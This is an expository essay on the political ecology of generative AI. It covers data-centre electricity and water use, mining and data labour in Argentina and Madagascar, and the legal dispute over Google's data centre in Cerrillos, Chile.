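# The political ecology of generative AI: who bears the environmental costs and who controls access

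## What political ecology asks about generative AI

Political ecology studies how political and economic power shapes the use of the environment, including who benefits and who is harmed. Generative AI is software trained on a very large body of examples to produce text, images, sound, video or code. It runs on specialised chips in data centres, and making and running those chips takes mined metals, electricity and usually water. The people who live near the mines, chip factories and power stations behind an AI service may or may not be the people who use it or profit from it. Political ecologists study what determines who ends up in each group.

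Political ecology took shape in the 1970s and 1980s, among geographers and anthropologists who thought that the usual explanations of environmental damage in poor countries left out politics. Michael Watts, in *Silent Violence* (1983), traced the 1970s famine in northern Nigeria to the effects of colonial rule and denied that drought alone had made it inevitable. Piers Blaikie, in *The Political Economy of Soil Erosion in Developing Countries* (1985), explained degraded land by pointing to policies that had taken land away from farmers, whom others blamed for over-using the soil. Later, James Fairhead and Melissa Leach showed that officials in West Africa had blamed villagers' controlled burning for destroying forests that the burning had helped to maintain.

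Raymond Bryant and Sinéad Bailey set out three assumptions that much of this work shares:

1. People do not share the costs and benefits of environmental change equally.
2. The unequal distribution reinforces or reduces the inequalities that already existed.
3. This in turn changes who holds power over whom.

Suppose a company builds a data centre in a dry valley. Households with shallow wells lose more than households with deep ones. The landowner who sold the site was probably well off already, so the gap between rich and poor widens, although it could narrow if the town spends the new tax revenue on its poorer residents. Once the town depends on that revenue, the company has more bargaining power in the next planning dispute.

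An environmental economist would usually describe the same case as an unpriced cost. The company doesn't pay for the damage it causes, so it causes too much, and a charge equal to the damage would correct this. Political ecologists may accept the charge, but they also ask who measures the damage, who is strong enough to demand payment, and why the company chose this valley. The measurement is not entirely neutral. If economists value clean water by what residents would pay for it, they put a lower price on damage to poor people.

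Environmental justice is closer to political ecology. It grew out of campaigns in the United States against toxic waste sites in Black and poor communities, and its central concern is whether people fairly share environmental harms and the say over them. Political ecologists often have the same concern, but they put more effort into explaining the distribution, including causes far from the polluted place, such as foreign buyers or old land law.

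### Ecologically unequal exchange

Much of the argument about AI's supply chain relies on the idea of ecologically unequal exchange, which is trade where one side gives up more materials, energy and environmental quality than the price reflects.

Country A sells country B 100 tonnes of mineral concentrate for $1 million. To produce it, A's miners dug up 10,000 tonnes of rock and used 50 million litres of water. B then sells A $1 million worth of servers, which took 500 tonnes of raw material and 5 million litres of water to make, all from within B. The trade balances in money, but A's exports took 9,500 more tonnes of material and 45 million more litres of water to produce than its imports did, and the waste rock stays in A.

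Christian Dorninger and colleagues did this kind of accounting for the world economy in 2020. They found that high-income countries were net importers of materials, energy, land and labour, counting everything used up along the supply chain, while also running a monetary surplus. Critics of the idea include Peter Somerville, who called the theory confused and internally inconsistent. The example shows one difficulty. A tonne of gravel and a tonne of mercury-laden sludge weigh the same, so a deficit in tonnes is at best a rough sign of harm, and it doesn't show whether A's people had a better option. Such a deficit is a reason to look more closely at a trade, but judging the trade requires local facts.

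### From the mine to the scrapyard

*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), a review for the German Informatics Society, summarizes much of what researchers know about each stage of the chain.

The environmental costs of generative AI start with the metals in its servers. An ordinary rack server weighs about 15.8 kg, most of it iron and steel, with roughly 1.4 kg of aluminium, 1 kg of copper, 60 g of tin and much smaller amounts of gold and tantalum. For every tonne of alumina, the intermediate product from which smelters make aluminium, refineries leave about 1.35 tonnes of caustic "red mud". The server contains only 0.3 g of tantalum, but a leading producer of the metal is the Democratic Republic of Congo, where mining often begins without an environmental assessment. AI servers need more copper and aluminium than ordinary ones,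 for power distribution and liquid cooling, but it is hard to establish how much more because their designs are proprietary.

Chip factories process each silicon wafer in more than 1,000 steps, using about 300 chemicals. The fluorinated gases used for etching warm the climate far more than the same weight of carbon dioxide, and they account for up to 80–90% of a factory's direct emissions, which exclude emissions from generating its electricity. A single large factory can use 38 million litres of water a day. Schön and colleagues give two estimates of the water that all the world's chip factories withdraw in a year, one below 200 billion litres and one of 450 billion, and neither separates AI chips from the rest. Google assessed its own accelerators, the chips designed for the parallel arithmetic that AI models need, and found that manufacturing and transport emitted between 208 and 585 kg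 of CO2-equivalent per chip (a unit that expresses other greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming). The assessment left out water and chemical waste.

Most of the impact comes once the servers are running, and the data-centre building itself seems to matter less. Construction made up under 5% of emissions in Google's assessment and under 1% in the French developer Mistral's, though another study put the initial emissions of a typical facility at nearly 3,800 tonnes.

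Training builds a generative AI model from data, and inference runs the finished model to answer a request. Training GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020 and has since replaced, took about 1,287 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity and emitted 552 tonnes of CO2-equivalent. Such totals depend heavily on what researchers include. For BLOOM, an open model of similar size, researchers put the emissions from training at 24.7 tonnes when they counted only the electricity used directly for computation, and at 50.5 tonnes when they added idle machines and hardware manufacturing.

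Inference uses very little energy per request, but the total is large. One 2025 benchmark put a short query to GPT-4o at 0.42 watt-hours, and OpenAI reported about 2.5 billion ChatGPT prompts a day. If every prompt used that much, one day's prompts would use about 1,050 MWh, or four-fifths of the electricity used to train GPT-3. In the same benchmark, long prompts to models that reason step by step used more than 33 watt-hours each.

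The chain ends in electronic waste. Generative AI may add a total of 1.2 to 5 million tonnes of it over the decade to 2030, while the world produces 62 million tonnes a year from all sources. Recyclers formally collect and document only about 22% of the yearly total.

### Turning electricity into carbon and water

Three ratios link a server's electricity use to its effects elsewhere, and they recur in almost every dispute about data centres.

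- Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is all the electricity a data centre uses, divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.2 means that cooling, lighting and electrical losses add 20%.
- Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the water a data centre uses on site, in litres, for each kilowatt-hour (kWh) its computing equipment uses.
- The grid emission factor is the carbon dioxide emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity on a given power grid.

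A server that draws a steady 1 kilowatt uses 8,760 kWh in a year. With a PUE of 1.2, the data centre uses 10,512 kWh to keep it running. The GPT-3 estimates imply about 0.43 kg of CO2-equivalent per kWh (552 tonnes divided by 1,287 MWh), and at that rate the server causes about 4.5 tonnes of emissions a year. Schön and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3 could consume 700,000 litres of water on site. Divided by the same 1,287 MWh, that is about 0.54 litres per kWh, or roughly 4,700 litres a year for the server's own 8,760 kWh.

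That figure covers only the water used at the data centre. The same estimate for GPT-3 came to 5.4 million litres once it included the water that power stations consume, which adds 3.65 litres per kWh. At that rate, our server consumes another 38,000 litres, about eight times as much as it uses on site, possibly from a river in a different region. A company that reports only on-site water therefore leaves out most of the total, at least on a grid like this one.

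Evaporative cooling usually saves electricity but uses more water, so an operator can improve its PUE while its WUE gets worse. If the same server moved to a grid that emits 0.05 kg of carbon dioxide per kWh, its emissions would fall to about half a tonne, but its on-site water use could stay the same.

Water withdrawal is all the water taken from a source, while consumption is the part not returned to it, mostly because it evaporates. Schön and colleagues cite a projection that AI could withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres a year by 2027. That figure includes water that would be returned to its source, generally warmer than before.

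### How much electricity is involved

The standard global figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. According to its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026), data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kWh) of electricity in 2025, up 17% in a year, and will use about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of world demand. World consumption in 2025 was 28,600 TWh, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate through 2027*, so data centres used about 1.7% of it. In November 2026 the agency still warned that data centre demand could double by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

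Those totals include video streaming, company databases and everything else that data centres do. For AI, the IEA gives only growth rates: electricity use in AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025 and should triple by 2030. Total data-centre use grew by about 70 TWh in 2025. If AI-focused centres caused all of that growth, their use rose from about 140 TWh to 210 TWh. It could have been higher only if other data centres used less than the year before. So AI-focused centres probably used at most about 0.7% of the world's electricity in 2025. This bound is rough because some AI also runs in ordinary data centres.

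### Brevini's framework

Several scholars have tried to bring these pieces together. André Holzapfel applied political ecology to creative AI in a 2022 chapter, and Paola Tubaro's "dual footprint" counts a model's data work (the paid human labour that prepares, labels or checks data) alongside its materials. The broadest recent attempt is Brevini's *Between Power and Nature* (2026), which proposes an "eco-political economy of AI".

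Brevini, a media scholar, starts from what political economists ask about the media: who owns the infrastructure, how the industry and governments influence each other, how companies organise the work, and how the technology reflects and justifies wider inequalities. She adds the physical side, which she thinks her colleagues have neglected, and divides AI's supply chain into three segments: mining and resource extraction; the energy, carbon and water involved in producing and running models; and digital waste. She also borrows four terms from work by Benjamin Sovacool and Björn-Ola Linnér on who loses from climate policy. Enclosure is the capture of public resources by private owners, exclusion is keeping people out of decisions, encroachment is ecological damage, and entrenchment is the worsening of inequality.

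The scheme usefully analyses ownership and pollution together, whereas engineering studies tend to measure one footprint at a time. Her evidence, with figures from 2019 to 2024, is less convincing. For mining, she cites a projection that EU lithium demand will rise by 3,500% by 2050, but that demand is mainly for batteries and reveals little about AI. For training, she cites emissions of 284 tonnes for a common language model. Schön and colleagues attribute what is evidently the same estimate (they print 313, and 284 metric tonnes are 313 US short tons) to neural architecture search, a computationally intensive procedure in which a computer tries out many designs for a model. In the same study, ordinary training of a model emitted roughly as much as one flight across the United States. Chip factories also have no clear place in the three segments, which is a real gap given how much water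 and how many chemicals they use.

### Objections

Some critics would say that this is a lot of theory for a small problem. Carbon Brief's *Five charts that put data centre energy use and emissions into context* reports that data centres accounted for just over 1% of the world's electricity demand and 0.5% of its CO2 emissions in 2024, with a central projection of 1% of emissions in 2030. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* likewise describes a 3% share of electricity in 2030 as limited. I think this objection largely holds for climate change, at least for this decade. A tonne of CO2 has the same warming effect wherever it is emitted, so the global share is the right measure.

 

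Data centres cluster, so a political ecologist can accept that AI is a small share of the world's resource use and still find that it is a large share of one town's. Global averages don't show local harms such as wells running dry. The IEA warns that data centres are large, concentrated loads that grow quickly and could raise electricity prices in some places.

A more serious worry is circularity. If the field starts by assuming that costs and benefits fall unequally, a researcher who finds inequality has only confirmed what the method assumed. Case selection makes this worse, because researchers rarely study data centres that nobody objects to. Schön and colleagues acknowledge a version of the problem. They focus on risks, concede that their report may seem pessimistic about technology, and list a non-systematic search and a reliance on English-language work among its limits. An account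 that covers only harms also misses possible gains. The IEA estimates that known uses of AI could save 3% of the world's final energy consumption by 2035 if companies and governments overcome the barriers to adopting them.

The best defence against the charge of circularity is to treat the assumption as a hypothesis and say what would count against it. If the people who live beside a data centre also receive most of its tax revenue, had a real chance to refuse it and could see its water records beforehand, the case doesn't fit, and a researcher should report that. This answers the charge for any single case. It doesn't correct for how the cases were selected, so nine disputes can show how unequal outcomes arise but not how common they are.

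The last objection is to dividing the world into a Global North of richer, industrialised countries and a Global South of poorer or formerly colonised ones, as writers in this field often do. The division fits some stages of the chain, such as Congolese tantalum, but fits others badly. The United States, Europe and China account for about 85% of data-centre electricity use, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025), so much of the local burden of running AI falls in countries that also build it. China belongs on both sides. It has some of the largest AI companies, and researchers have found raised levels of rare earths in the air downwind of mining waste at Baotou, its largest rare-earth centre. The Gulf states are rich and now buy AI infrastructure, but several were formerly under foreign control. Red mud from aluminium production did some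 of its worst damage inside the European Union, when a storage pond failed at Ajka in Hungary in 2010.

North and South are fair terms for positions in world trade as a whole, and the averages Dorninger and colleagues calculated at that scale are real. For a particular mine or power plant, it is more informative to name the place, the company and the group affected, and to use North and South only as shorthand.

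### The four questions

The same four questions apply to every case, from the mines to the music platforms.

- Who bears the costs? This covers pollution, water, land, electricity bills and badly paid work. Measured harm needs separating from harm that a company's permit would allow or that opponents predict.
- Who gets the benefits? Profits, wages and tax revenue count here, and so does access to the models themselves.
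- Who decides? The answer may be a planning authority, a court, a government that controls chip exports, or a company that sets the terms of a licence. It also matters whether the people affected could have stopped or changed the project.
- Who holds the information? Often only the operator knows how much water or power a site uses, and outsiders work from estimates. Even published figures can mislead. Microsoft's water use rose 34% between 2021 and 2022, to about 6.4 million cubic metres. Brevini gives that volume (in gallons) as consumption, and Schön and colleagues give it as withdrawal, so a reader who wants to know how much water was actually lost has to go back to the company's own accounts.

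## Minerals and data work from Argentina and Madagascar

Argentina and Madagascar each supply AI's leading countries with both minerals and data work. In *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence*, the economic sociologist Paola Tubaro (2025) argues that researchers should study the two exports together because they move through similar value chains. Technology companies buy both from distant suppliers, usually through intermediaries, and people near the suppliers bear some of the harm. Tubaro traces Argentina's lithium and data work to the United States, Madagascar's nickel and cobalt to Japan and South Korea, and Madagascar's data work to France.

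Data work includes labelling pictures and producing the speech data used to build speech recognisers. Some workers record their voices, and others transcribe the recordings and note the speaker's mood or the background noise. Once a model is in use, workers check its answers, try to provoke harmful ones, or take over when the software fails. Tubaro cites a market-research estimate of $3.77 billion for such services in 2024 and $17.1 billion in 2030, or growth of almost 29% a year.

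### From carbon to materials and labour

William Rees proposed the first footprint in 1992 as the area of land a population needs to produce what it consumes and absorb its waste. The carbon footprint uses kilograms of CO2-equivalent instead of land area, and the water footprint uses volumes of water. Researchers have applied both to data centres, but neither measures how mining depletes mineral deposits. The material footprint does this by counting tonnes of material. A variant, the resource depletion footprint, gives scarcer elements more weight, so a kilogram of a rare metal counts for more than a kilogram of iron.

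Other researchers treated labour as one more input. Ali Alsamawi and colleagues defined a nation's employment footprint as its domestic employment plus the jobs along its foreign supply chains. If a country has 10 million workers and its imports take another 4 million people abroad to produce, its employment footprint is 14 million. Moana Simas and colleagues counted only "bad labour", which includes damage to workers' health, insecure jobs, child labour and forced labour. They found that more than half of the bad labour behind rich regions' consumption took place in poorer regions.

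Tubaro discusses the material and labour footprints together but calculates neither. Official statistics don't define AI or data work well enough to trace them through the trade tables that footprint researchers normally use. Some of the indicators don't fit either, since there is no evidence so far of forced labour in data work. She therefore uses the footprint to link each impact to a place and a group of people, and she calls the exercise exploratory. It relies on published research and official data, informed by her years of fieldwork. This approach is sensible for data work, where good totals don't exist, but much better numbers exist for minerals, and they change the argument.

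### Argentina: lithium and a second income in dollars

Argentina produced 23,000 tonnes of lithium in 2025, up from 13,800 the year before, according to the US Geological Survey summary *Lithium* (Jaskula, 2026). That was about 8% of world production, excluding the United States, whose output is confidential. Tubaro, using the previous year's edition, ranks Argentina fourth among producers and first for known resources. In the new edition, Argentina is the fifth-largest producer, behind Zimbabwe, and its resources of 28 million tonnes are slightly smaller than the United States' 30 million. Yet the United States had only one commercial-scale lithium operation, and its lithium mining and milling employed about 70 people.

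From 2021 to 2024, Argentina supplied 43% of US lithium imports, an average of about 1,300 of 3,100 tonnes a year. That is roughly a tenth of what Argentina produced in 2024, so the trade matters more to US buyers than to Argentina's mines. Argentina's other main customers are China, Japan and South Korea, where much of the world's equipment is made.

Tubaro lists two harms from mining, depletion of the deposits and conflict. Argentina had 28 social conflicts over mining of all kinds in 2022, fewer than Chile or Mexico but more than Brazil. Its main lithium operations pump brine from beneath salt flats, so disputes near them are often about water. Tubaro gives no measurements of damage at any site.

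The data workers are not among Argentina's poorest people. Many are men in their twenties and thirties with university degrees and a main job elsewhere. They want dollars because the peso has been unreliable and, for years, a dollar was worth more outside the official market. For example, if the official rate is 500 pesos to the dollar and the informal rate is 900, a worker who earns $100 gets 50,000 pesos at the official rate and 90,000 at the informal one. To get the better rate, workers have to use a combination of virtual wallets, digital dollar accounts, cryptocurrency and black-market dealers. Argentina lifted most currency controls on individuals in April 2025, which has probably reduced this advantage since researchers did their interviews.

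Platform work pays little and provides almost no protection, while historically strong labour law covers conventional jobs in Argentina. Most workers therefore keep their main job and add a few hours of tasks. Turnover is lower than in neighbouring countries, which Tubaro takes as a sign that people need the extra income for a long time.

This arrangement is the basis for her claim that the platforms "free-ride" on local employers. For example, an accountant in Buenos Aires might work for a firm that contributes to his health insurance and pension, and label data in the evenings for an American platform that contributes to neither. He can accept the platform's rate because his employer covers him. Someone who lived on platform work alone would have to earn more per task or go without insurance.

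The platform clearly benefits from protection it hasn't paid for. Whether the Argentine employer loses anything is less clear, since the firm would owe the same contributions if the accountant had no second job. The employer is worse off only if the platform work makes the accountant worse at his main job. The argument also doesn't apply to workers whose main job is self-employment, because they have no employer whose contributions the platform could benefit from. Tubaro's other point, about tax, is more straightforward, because the state loses revenue when workers change their dollars informally and the income escapes taxation.

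### Madagascar: Ambatovy and the annotation firms

Ambatovy, which produces nickel and cobalt from the same ore, is the largest foreign investment Madagascar has ever received. In 2023, East Asian countries, including Japan and South Korea, took about two thirds of Madagascar's nickel exports and almost half of its cobalt exports. In 2021, the mining sector provided 32.2% of the country's exports and 4.8% of its GDP, but only 1.07% of government revenue.

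Part of the explanation is the mining code, which offers investors favourable tax treatment and free access to foreign currency. Another part may be that Ambatovy has been a bad investment, since a mine that makes no profit pays little tax on profits. Sumitomo, the Japanese trading house that owned 54% of it, put in $3 billion over two decades and recorded $2.5 billion in losses, according to Reuters' *Sumitomo finances Ambatovy stake sale to exit project, sources say* (2026). It has now left, taking a further loss of $418 million and lending the buyers money to complete the deal. A rich country's company therefore lost money on a poor country's ore, although East Asian manufacturers did get the metal.

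Transparency International's Madagascan branch has reported harm to communities near the mine, and there are wider concerns about the island's unique plants and animals. Mining creates few jobs and has few links to local businesses. Almost half the population doesn't know how large the country's mineral wealth is. Madagascar has joined an international transparency scheme for mining and oil, but Tubaro describes its progress as limited.

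Data work in Madagascar differs considerably from that in Argentina. Home internet access is very expensive, so most workers go to an office, where a small local company pays them a salary and supplies the computer. The clients are mostly French start-ups, which benefit from the language and legal traditions left by French colonial rule. Nine out of ten workers are under 35, three quarters have a higher-education degree, and more than two thirds are men. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence (2024)*, a four-country study, describes a similar workforce of educated young people in insecure positions in Venezuela and Brazil.

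Tubaro finds conditions worse in Madagascar, although a salaried office job is, on paper, better than piecework on a platform. The jobs are often temporary, part of the pay depends on performance targets, and total pay is low for the cost of living in the capital, Antananarivo. Many younger workers live with their parents, and those with children struggle to cover their expenses. Promotion is difficult because French clients keep control of the work or give the middle-management jobs to contractors in North Africa. Workers hope to emigrate or find something better nearby, but richer countries are tightening border controls and the local job market is stagnant.

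In Madagascar, the family covers what the wage does not. The same question arises as in Argentina, because parents might otherwise have been housing an unemployed graduate, and a small salary would then be a relief to them. But the comparison between the two countries supports Tubaro's conclusion that formal employment doesn't guarantee decent conditions. The local company is the legal employer, but it competes with other suppliers for contracts and can't easily pay more than the client's price allows. Tubaro gives no hourly or monthly wages for either country, so readers can't check how far pay falls short of living costs.

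### What the two countries gain

Argentina earns export income from lithium, but the amount swings widely with the price. Much lithium is sold as lithium carbonate, and one tonne of lithium makes about 5.3 tonnes of carbonate. At the average US contract price in 2025, about $9,000 per tonne of carbonate, Argentina's output that year would have been worth roughly $1.1 billion. At the 2022 price of $63,700, the same quantity would have been worth $7.8 billion. Argentina also gets investment in mining infrastructure, although economic instability has discouraged the investment needed to process more lithium at home. The five largest lithium producers that the think tank IISD (2026) lists are Chilean, American, Chinese and British companies. The proposed Stargate Argentina data centre would be an attempt to move beyond supplying minerals into a higher-value part of the AI supply chain.

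Madagascar gains mostly foreign currency from mining, and even this is vulnerable. A cyclone hit the nickel miner Ambatovy in February 2026, and the company was still restarting production in June, according to Reuters' *Madagascan miner Ambatovy resumes nickel production after cyclone* (2026). Data work has given the country a service export and many graduates their first job. It has also added to an existing industry of call centres and data entry, which has made Madagascar the second-largest provider of computing services in French-speaking Africa.

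A host country's bargaining power depends partly on its share of the market. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines 73% of the world's cobalt. When low prices cut its tax income, it banned cobalt exports in February 2025 and later replaced the ban with quotas. The price of cobalt hydroxide, its main cobalt export, more than quadrupled during the year, according to the Cobalt Institute's *Cobalt Market Report 2025* (2026). But the policy also interrupted exports for a long time, since approval delays kept any cobalt from leaving the country under the quotas until 2026. Madagascar's share is too small for it to attempt anything similar. Ambatovy planned to produce 250 tonnes of cobalt in June 2026, a rate equal to about 1% of world mine output.

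### Starting from the chip

Whereas Tubaro begins with two exporting countries, Ana Valdivia's *The supply chain capitalism of AI* (2024) begins with the graphics processing unit (GPU), the accelerator on which most AI models run. Valdivia takes the term "supply chain capitalism" from the anthropologist Anna Tsing, who used it for networks of subcontractors that are legally independent but subject to the discipline of the whole chain. Nvidia designs GPUs and pays others, chiefly the Taiwanese company TSMC, to make them. Nvidia's 2022 conflict minerals report listed 259 companies that supplied gold, tantalum, tin and tungsten. Such reports generally identify smelters and refiners, which combine ore from many mines, so even Nvidia may be unable to trace a particular chip's minerals to a particular village.

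The places along Valdivia's chain don't divide neatly into North and South. Some of the purest quartz for silicon comes from Spruce Pine, North Carolina. In wealthy Taiwan, the government gave chip factories priority over farms for water during the severe drought of 2021. At the end of the chain, a researcher found discarded GPUs at a large electronic-waste dump in Accra, Ghana.

Valdivia's main fieldwork was in Querétaro, a dry region of Mexico that had 10 data centres in 2023 and plans for 18 more. She met a man from Maconí, an Indigenous community 150 km from the state capital, who described spending four hours a day fetching water. He attributed the shortage to drought and a mine. Valdivia sees data centres as a future risk to Maconí, because the capital's industrial parks could draw on the community's water.

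Valdivia (2026), in *Follow the Thing*, also lists the materials in a GPU, which is mainly silicon, with aluminium, copper, tin, tantalum, gold, silver, zinc and palladium. The list does not include lithium, cobalt or nickel, the three minerals in Tubaro's cases. Chipmakers use small amounts of cobalt and nickel, but Tubaro's minerals are connected to AI mainly through batteries.

### How much of the mining belongs to AI?

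AI probably accounts for only a small share of lithium demand. Jaskula estimates that 88% of the world's lithium goes into batteries, most of them for vehicles. The Environmental and Energy Study Institute (EESI) attributes about 90% of demand in 2025 to vehicles and electricity storage, with vehicles making up the vast majority. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, attributes 62% of demand in 2024 to clean technologies, so the categories evidently differ.

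AI training makes a data centre's power use rise and fall within a second, and operators increasingly install batteries to smooth it. The IEA expects that data centres could have 20–25 gigawatts (GW) of battery storage by 2030, but does not say how long these batteries could run. If they could all run for four hours, 25 GW would store 100 gigawatt-hours (GWh). The world used more than 1,500 GWh of new batteries in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026). As a rough upper estimate, which assumes that every data-centre battery uses lithium and serves AI, installing 100 GWh over five years would take just over 1% of that amount each year.

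The Cobalt Institute, an industry body, reports cobalt demand of 276,000 tonnes in 2025. Electric vehicles used 113,000 tonnes, portable electronics 93,000, and superalloys, mostly for aircraft engines and similar uses, 20,000. Data centres have no category of their own. Most nickel goes into stainless steel, and a smaller share goes into batteries.

Counting portable electronics could raise AI's share, because people use AI on phones and laptops. Tubaro cites a life-cycle study of an image-generation service in which users' devices and web servers accounted for almost all the minerals. But few people buy a phone only to use AI, so the result depends on how much of the phone's mineral use the researcher attributes to AI.

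Investment trends also suggest that AI is not an important source of demand for lithium, nickel and cobalt. The largest technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital projects in 2025. If that spending had created much demand for these metals, mining companies would have had a good reason to expand. Instead, companies focused on these metals cut their investment by 20% that year, after a period of oversupply and low prices.

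AI has a larger effect on some other minerals. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that data centres' demand for gallium in 2030 could equal up to 10% of today's supply, almost all of which China refines. The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030*, a summary of the same research for investors, gives increases equal to 2% of 2024 demand for copper and 3% for rare earths. *Metals at scale for AI at scale* (Allgood and Hulak, 2025) puts the total at 60–75 tonnes of minerals per megawatt of capacity, mainly in power and cooling equipment rather than servers. One 80-megawatt Microsoft site in Chicago, including its power connections, took about 2,100 tonnes of copper.

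Congolese mines produce cobalt as a by-product of copper, typically about one tonne for every ten tonnes of copper. High copper prices kept the mines running even while the government blocked cobalt exports. A data centre that buys copper therefore helps to pay for cobalt mining, even if it buys no cobalt. This complicates the accounting, because dividing a mine's pollution between the two metals by weight gives a different answer from dividing it by price.

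*Your AI-generated image of a cat riding a banana*, by Bhardwaj and Gansauer, says that children digging for minerals in Congo are behind the output of language models. Child labour in small-scale Congolese mining is a serious problem. But the Cobalt Institute estimates that such mining supplied under 2% of the world's cobalt at the end of 2024, and cobalt goes mainly to vehicles and portable electronics. The share was low because prices were very low at the time, and tonnage is a poor guide to how many people dig by hand. Even so, rules on how battery and car makers buy cobalt could help these children much more than persuading people to stop generating images, which would do almost nothing for them.

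### What follows if AI's share is small

Suppose a lithium mine uses a million litres of fresh water a day and AI accounts for 1% of lithium demand, making AI's proportional share 10,000 litres a day. If all AI companies stopped buying lithium, the mine would almost certainly stay open and the village beside it would notice no difference. The village's case against the mine would be just as strong, but it is mainly against the mining company, the regulator and the car industry.

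Tubaro could fairly reply that she set out to map impacts and never claimed that AI was the main cause. But a map without quantities could connect any industry that uses batteries to any lithium mine. She also argues that the leading AI producers should bear responsibility for the footprint because they trigger it, and that conclusion depends heavily on whether they trigger 1% of it or half. Tantalum, gallium or copper would have been a better test, and Argentina and Madagascar each have deposits of at least one of them.

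The labour half of the dual footprint doesn't have this weakness. When a worker in Antananarivo labels images to train a model, the task exists only because of AI, and the client could improve the worker's conditions by paying more and requiring its supplier to pass the money on. The two exports have similar geography and intermediaries, as Tubaro says, but an AI company has far more control over a labelling contract than over a nickel mine.

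Her practical proposals are therefore more promising for data work. She suggests that developers who report a model's emissions should also report how many data workers they used, where these people lived, what instructions they received and what they earned. Today the clients and their contractors hold most of this information. She also points to French and German laws that make large companies responsible for conditions along their supply chains. But those laws were designed for multinationals, and Madagascar's annotation firms work mostly for start-ups, so the laws would probably not cover many of the contracts she describes.

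## Google's data centre in Cerrillos, Chile

AI companies have little influence over lithium mines, but a company that builds a data centre chooses where to put it and how to cool it. Google has been trying since 2019 to build one in Cerrillos, a municipality in south-west Santiago. The first design would have used groundwater for cooling, and residents fought it until Google dropped it in 2024. Google filed a second design, which uses air cooling, in July 2026. In October 2026 Chile's environmental assessment service (SEA) decided that this $200 million project doesn't need an environmental assessment.

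The dispute began three years before ChatGPT was released, and generative AI may turn out to be a small part of what the site does. La Batalla, a local outlet, says Google's data centres run search, Gmail, YouTube and its cloud business. But AI data centres use the same cooling methods and fall under the same planning rules, and Chile has a national plan to become the region's AI hub, according to Columbia Political Review's *AI’s Boom is Paid in Water* (2026).

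### How the first project won approval

Under Chile's environmental assessment system, a developer that expects significant harm has to prepare a full impact study, while one that expects none can submit a shorter declaration showing why. Google's subsidiary Dataluna submitted a declaration, and SEA began reviewing it in July 2019. A request for public participation arrived a month later, and the authorities refused it as too late.

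Residents who learned of the project that year formed MOSACAT, the Socio-Environmental Community Movement for Water and Territory. Two of its members, the journalist Rodrigo Cavieres and the former teacher Tania Rodríguez, spoke to Rüsberg for *We saw a state apparatus completely subordinated to corporate interests*. Central Chile had been in severe drought since 2010, and Cerrillos sits above an aquifer that supplies local communities.

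The state water agency had restricted new rights to pump from this aquifer, the Santiago Central, since 2005. In November 2019 it banned them because existing commitments exceeded the available water. Google didn't need new rights because it already held four from elsewhere in the aquifer, and the agency let it move them to three wells on the Cerrillos site.

The ruling by the Segundo Tribunal Ambiental (2024), Santiago's environmental court, describes how the agency then changed its position within a week. On 31 January 2020, it complained that Google's groundwater model left out the direct recharge of the aquifer. The model predicted that water levels would fall by 60 cm, which the agency could not rule out as a significant impact. SEA asked it to clarify. On 7 February, the agency replied that the previous owners of the water rights had not paid the fee for unused rights since 2007, so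 they had presumably been pumping. If so, the project would only move the pumping and would have no effect. The agency added that it lacked field evidence for this and that Google's hydrological information was deficient. The regional commission approved the project on 24 February.

The agency's argument was partly right, since moving a pump within an aquifer doesn't increase total extraction. But it does lower the water level in wells near the new site, as the agency expected. Chile also charges the fee mainly to owners who haven't built the works to extract their water, so the missing payments were weak evidence of how much anyone had pumped.

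### The court's ruling

The municipality and a group of residents took the case to court. In February 2022, while the case was pending, Google asked SEA whether it could replace the water-based cooling towers with air-cooled chillers, and in June SEA answered that the change needed no assessment. The municipality and thirteen residents then withdrew their claims, according to Roa Núñez (2026) in *Solicitan a CIDH pedir explicaciones a Chile por cambiar regulaciones*.

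That left one claimant, Claudia Fuentes Lizama. Google's subsidiary argued that she now lived in another municipality and that her complaint about groundwater was out of date. At the hearing, only the lawyers for SEA and the company spoke. The Segundo Tribunal Ambiental decided the case anyway, because SEA's 2022 answer had not changed the permit, which still described a water-cooled data centre.

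On 26 February 2024 the judges partly annulled the permit. They reasoned that because the aquifer was highly vulnerable, the assessment should have considered the worst case, including the effect of climate change on the water supply. SEA had replied that the rules it had to apply did not cover climate change. The judges accepted that no rule expressly required SEA to consider it, but relied on the precautionary principle and an earlier Supreme Court judgment. They also found the water agency's statements contradictory. They sent the assessment back to an earlier stage and suspended the rest of the permit until the assessment was complete.

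The judges found that neither Google nor the authorities had shown that the data centre would not damage the aquifer, though they did not find that it would. A developer could fairly object that the judges held a 2020 permit to a requirement that no regulation contained at the time. But the drought was common knowledge, and the agency had banned new pumping rights three months before the approval.

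Google Chile told La Tercera (2024) that it would keep working with the authorities. That September it gave up the original design. Google had proposed air cooling two years before the ruling, although news reports often present it as a response to the ruling. The lawsuits and protests probably contributed to the proposal, which persuaded the municipality to drop its case. The ruling's main effect was that Google could no longer rely on a permit for the water-cooled version.

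### How cooling trades water for electricity

Almost all the electricity that servers use turns into heat. In a typical evaporative system, the heat leaves the building in four steps:

1. Air or a liquid carries it from the servers to a loop of chilled water.
2. A chiller, which works like a large refrigerator, moves it to a second loop of warmer water.
3. Pumps send this warmer water to a cooling tower, where it trickles down through moving outside air. A small part evaporates and takes heat with it, and the rest returns to the chiller.
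4. Evaporation leaves minerals behind, so the operator regularly drains some of the water and tops up the loop.

An air-cooled chiller works without a cooling tower by circulating refrigerant through closed pipes. The refrigerant absorbs the heat, and a compressor squeezes it until it is hotter than the outside air. Fans then blow outside air over the pipes to cool the refrigerant, and the cycle repeats. The operator fills the pipes once and loses almost no refrigerant.

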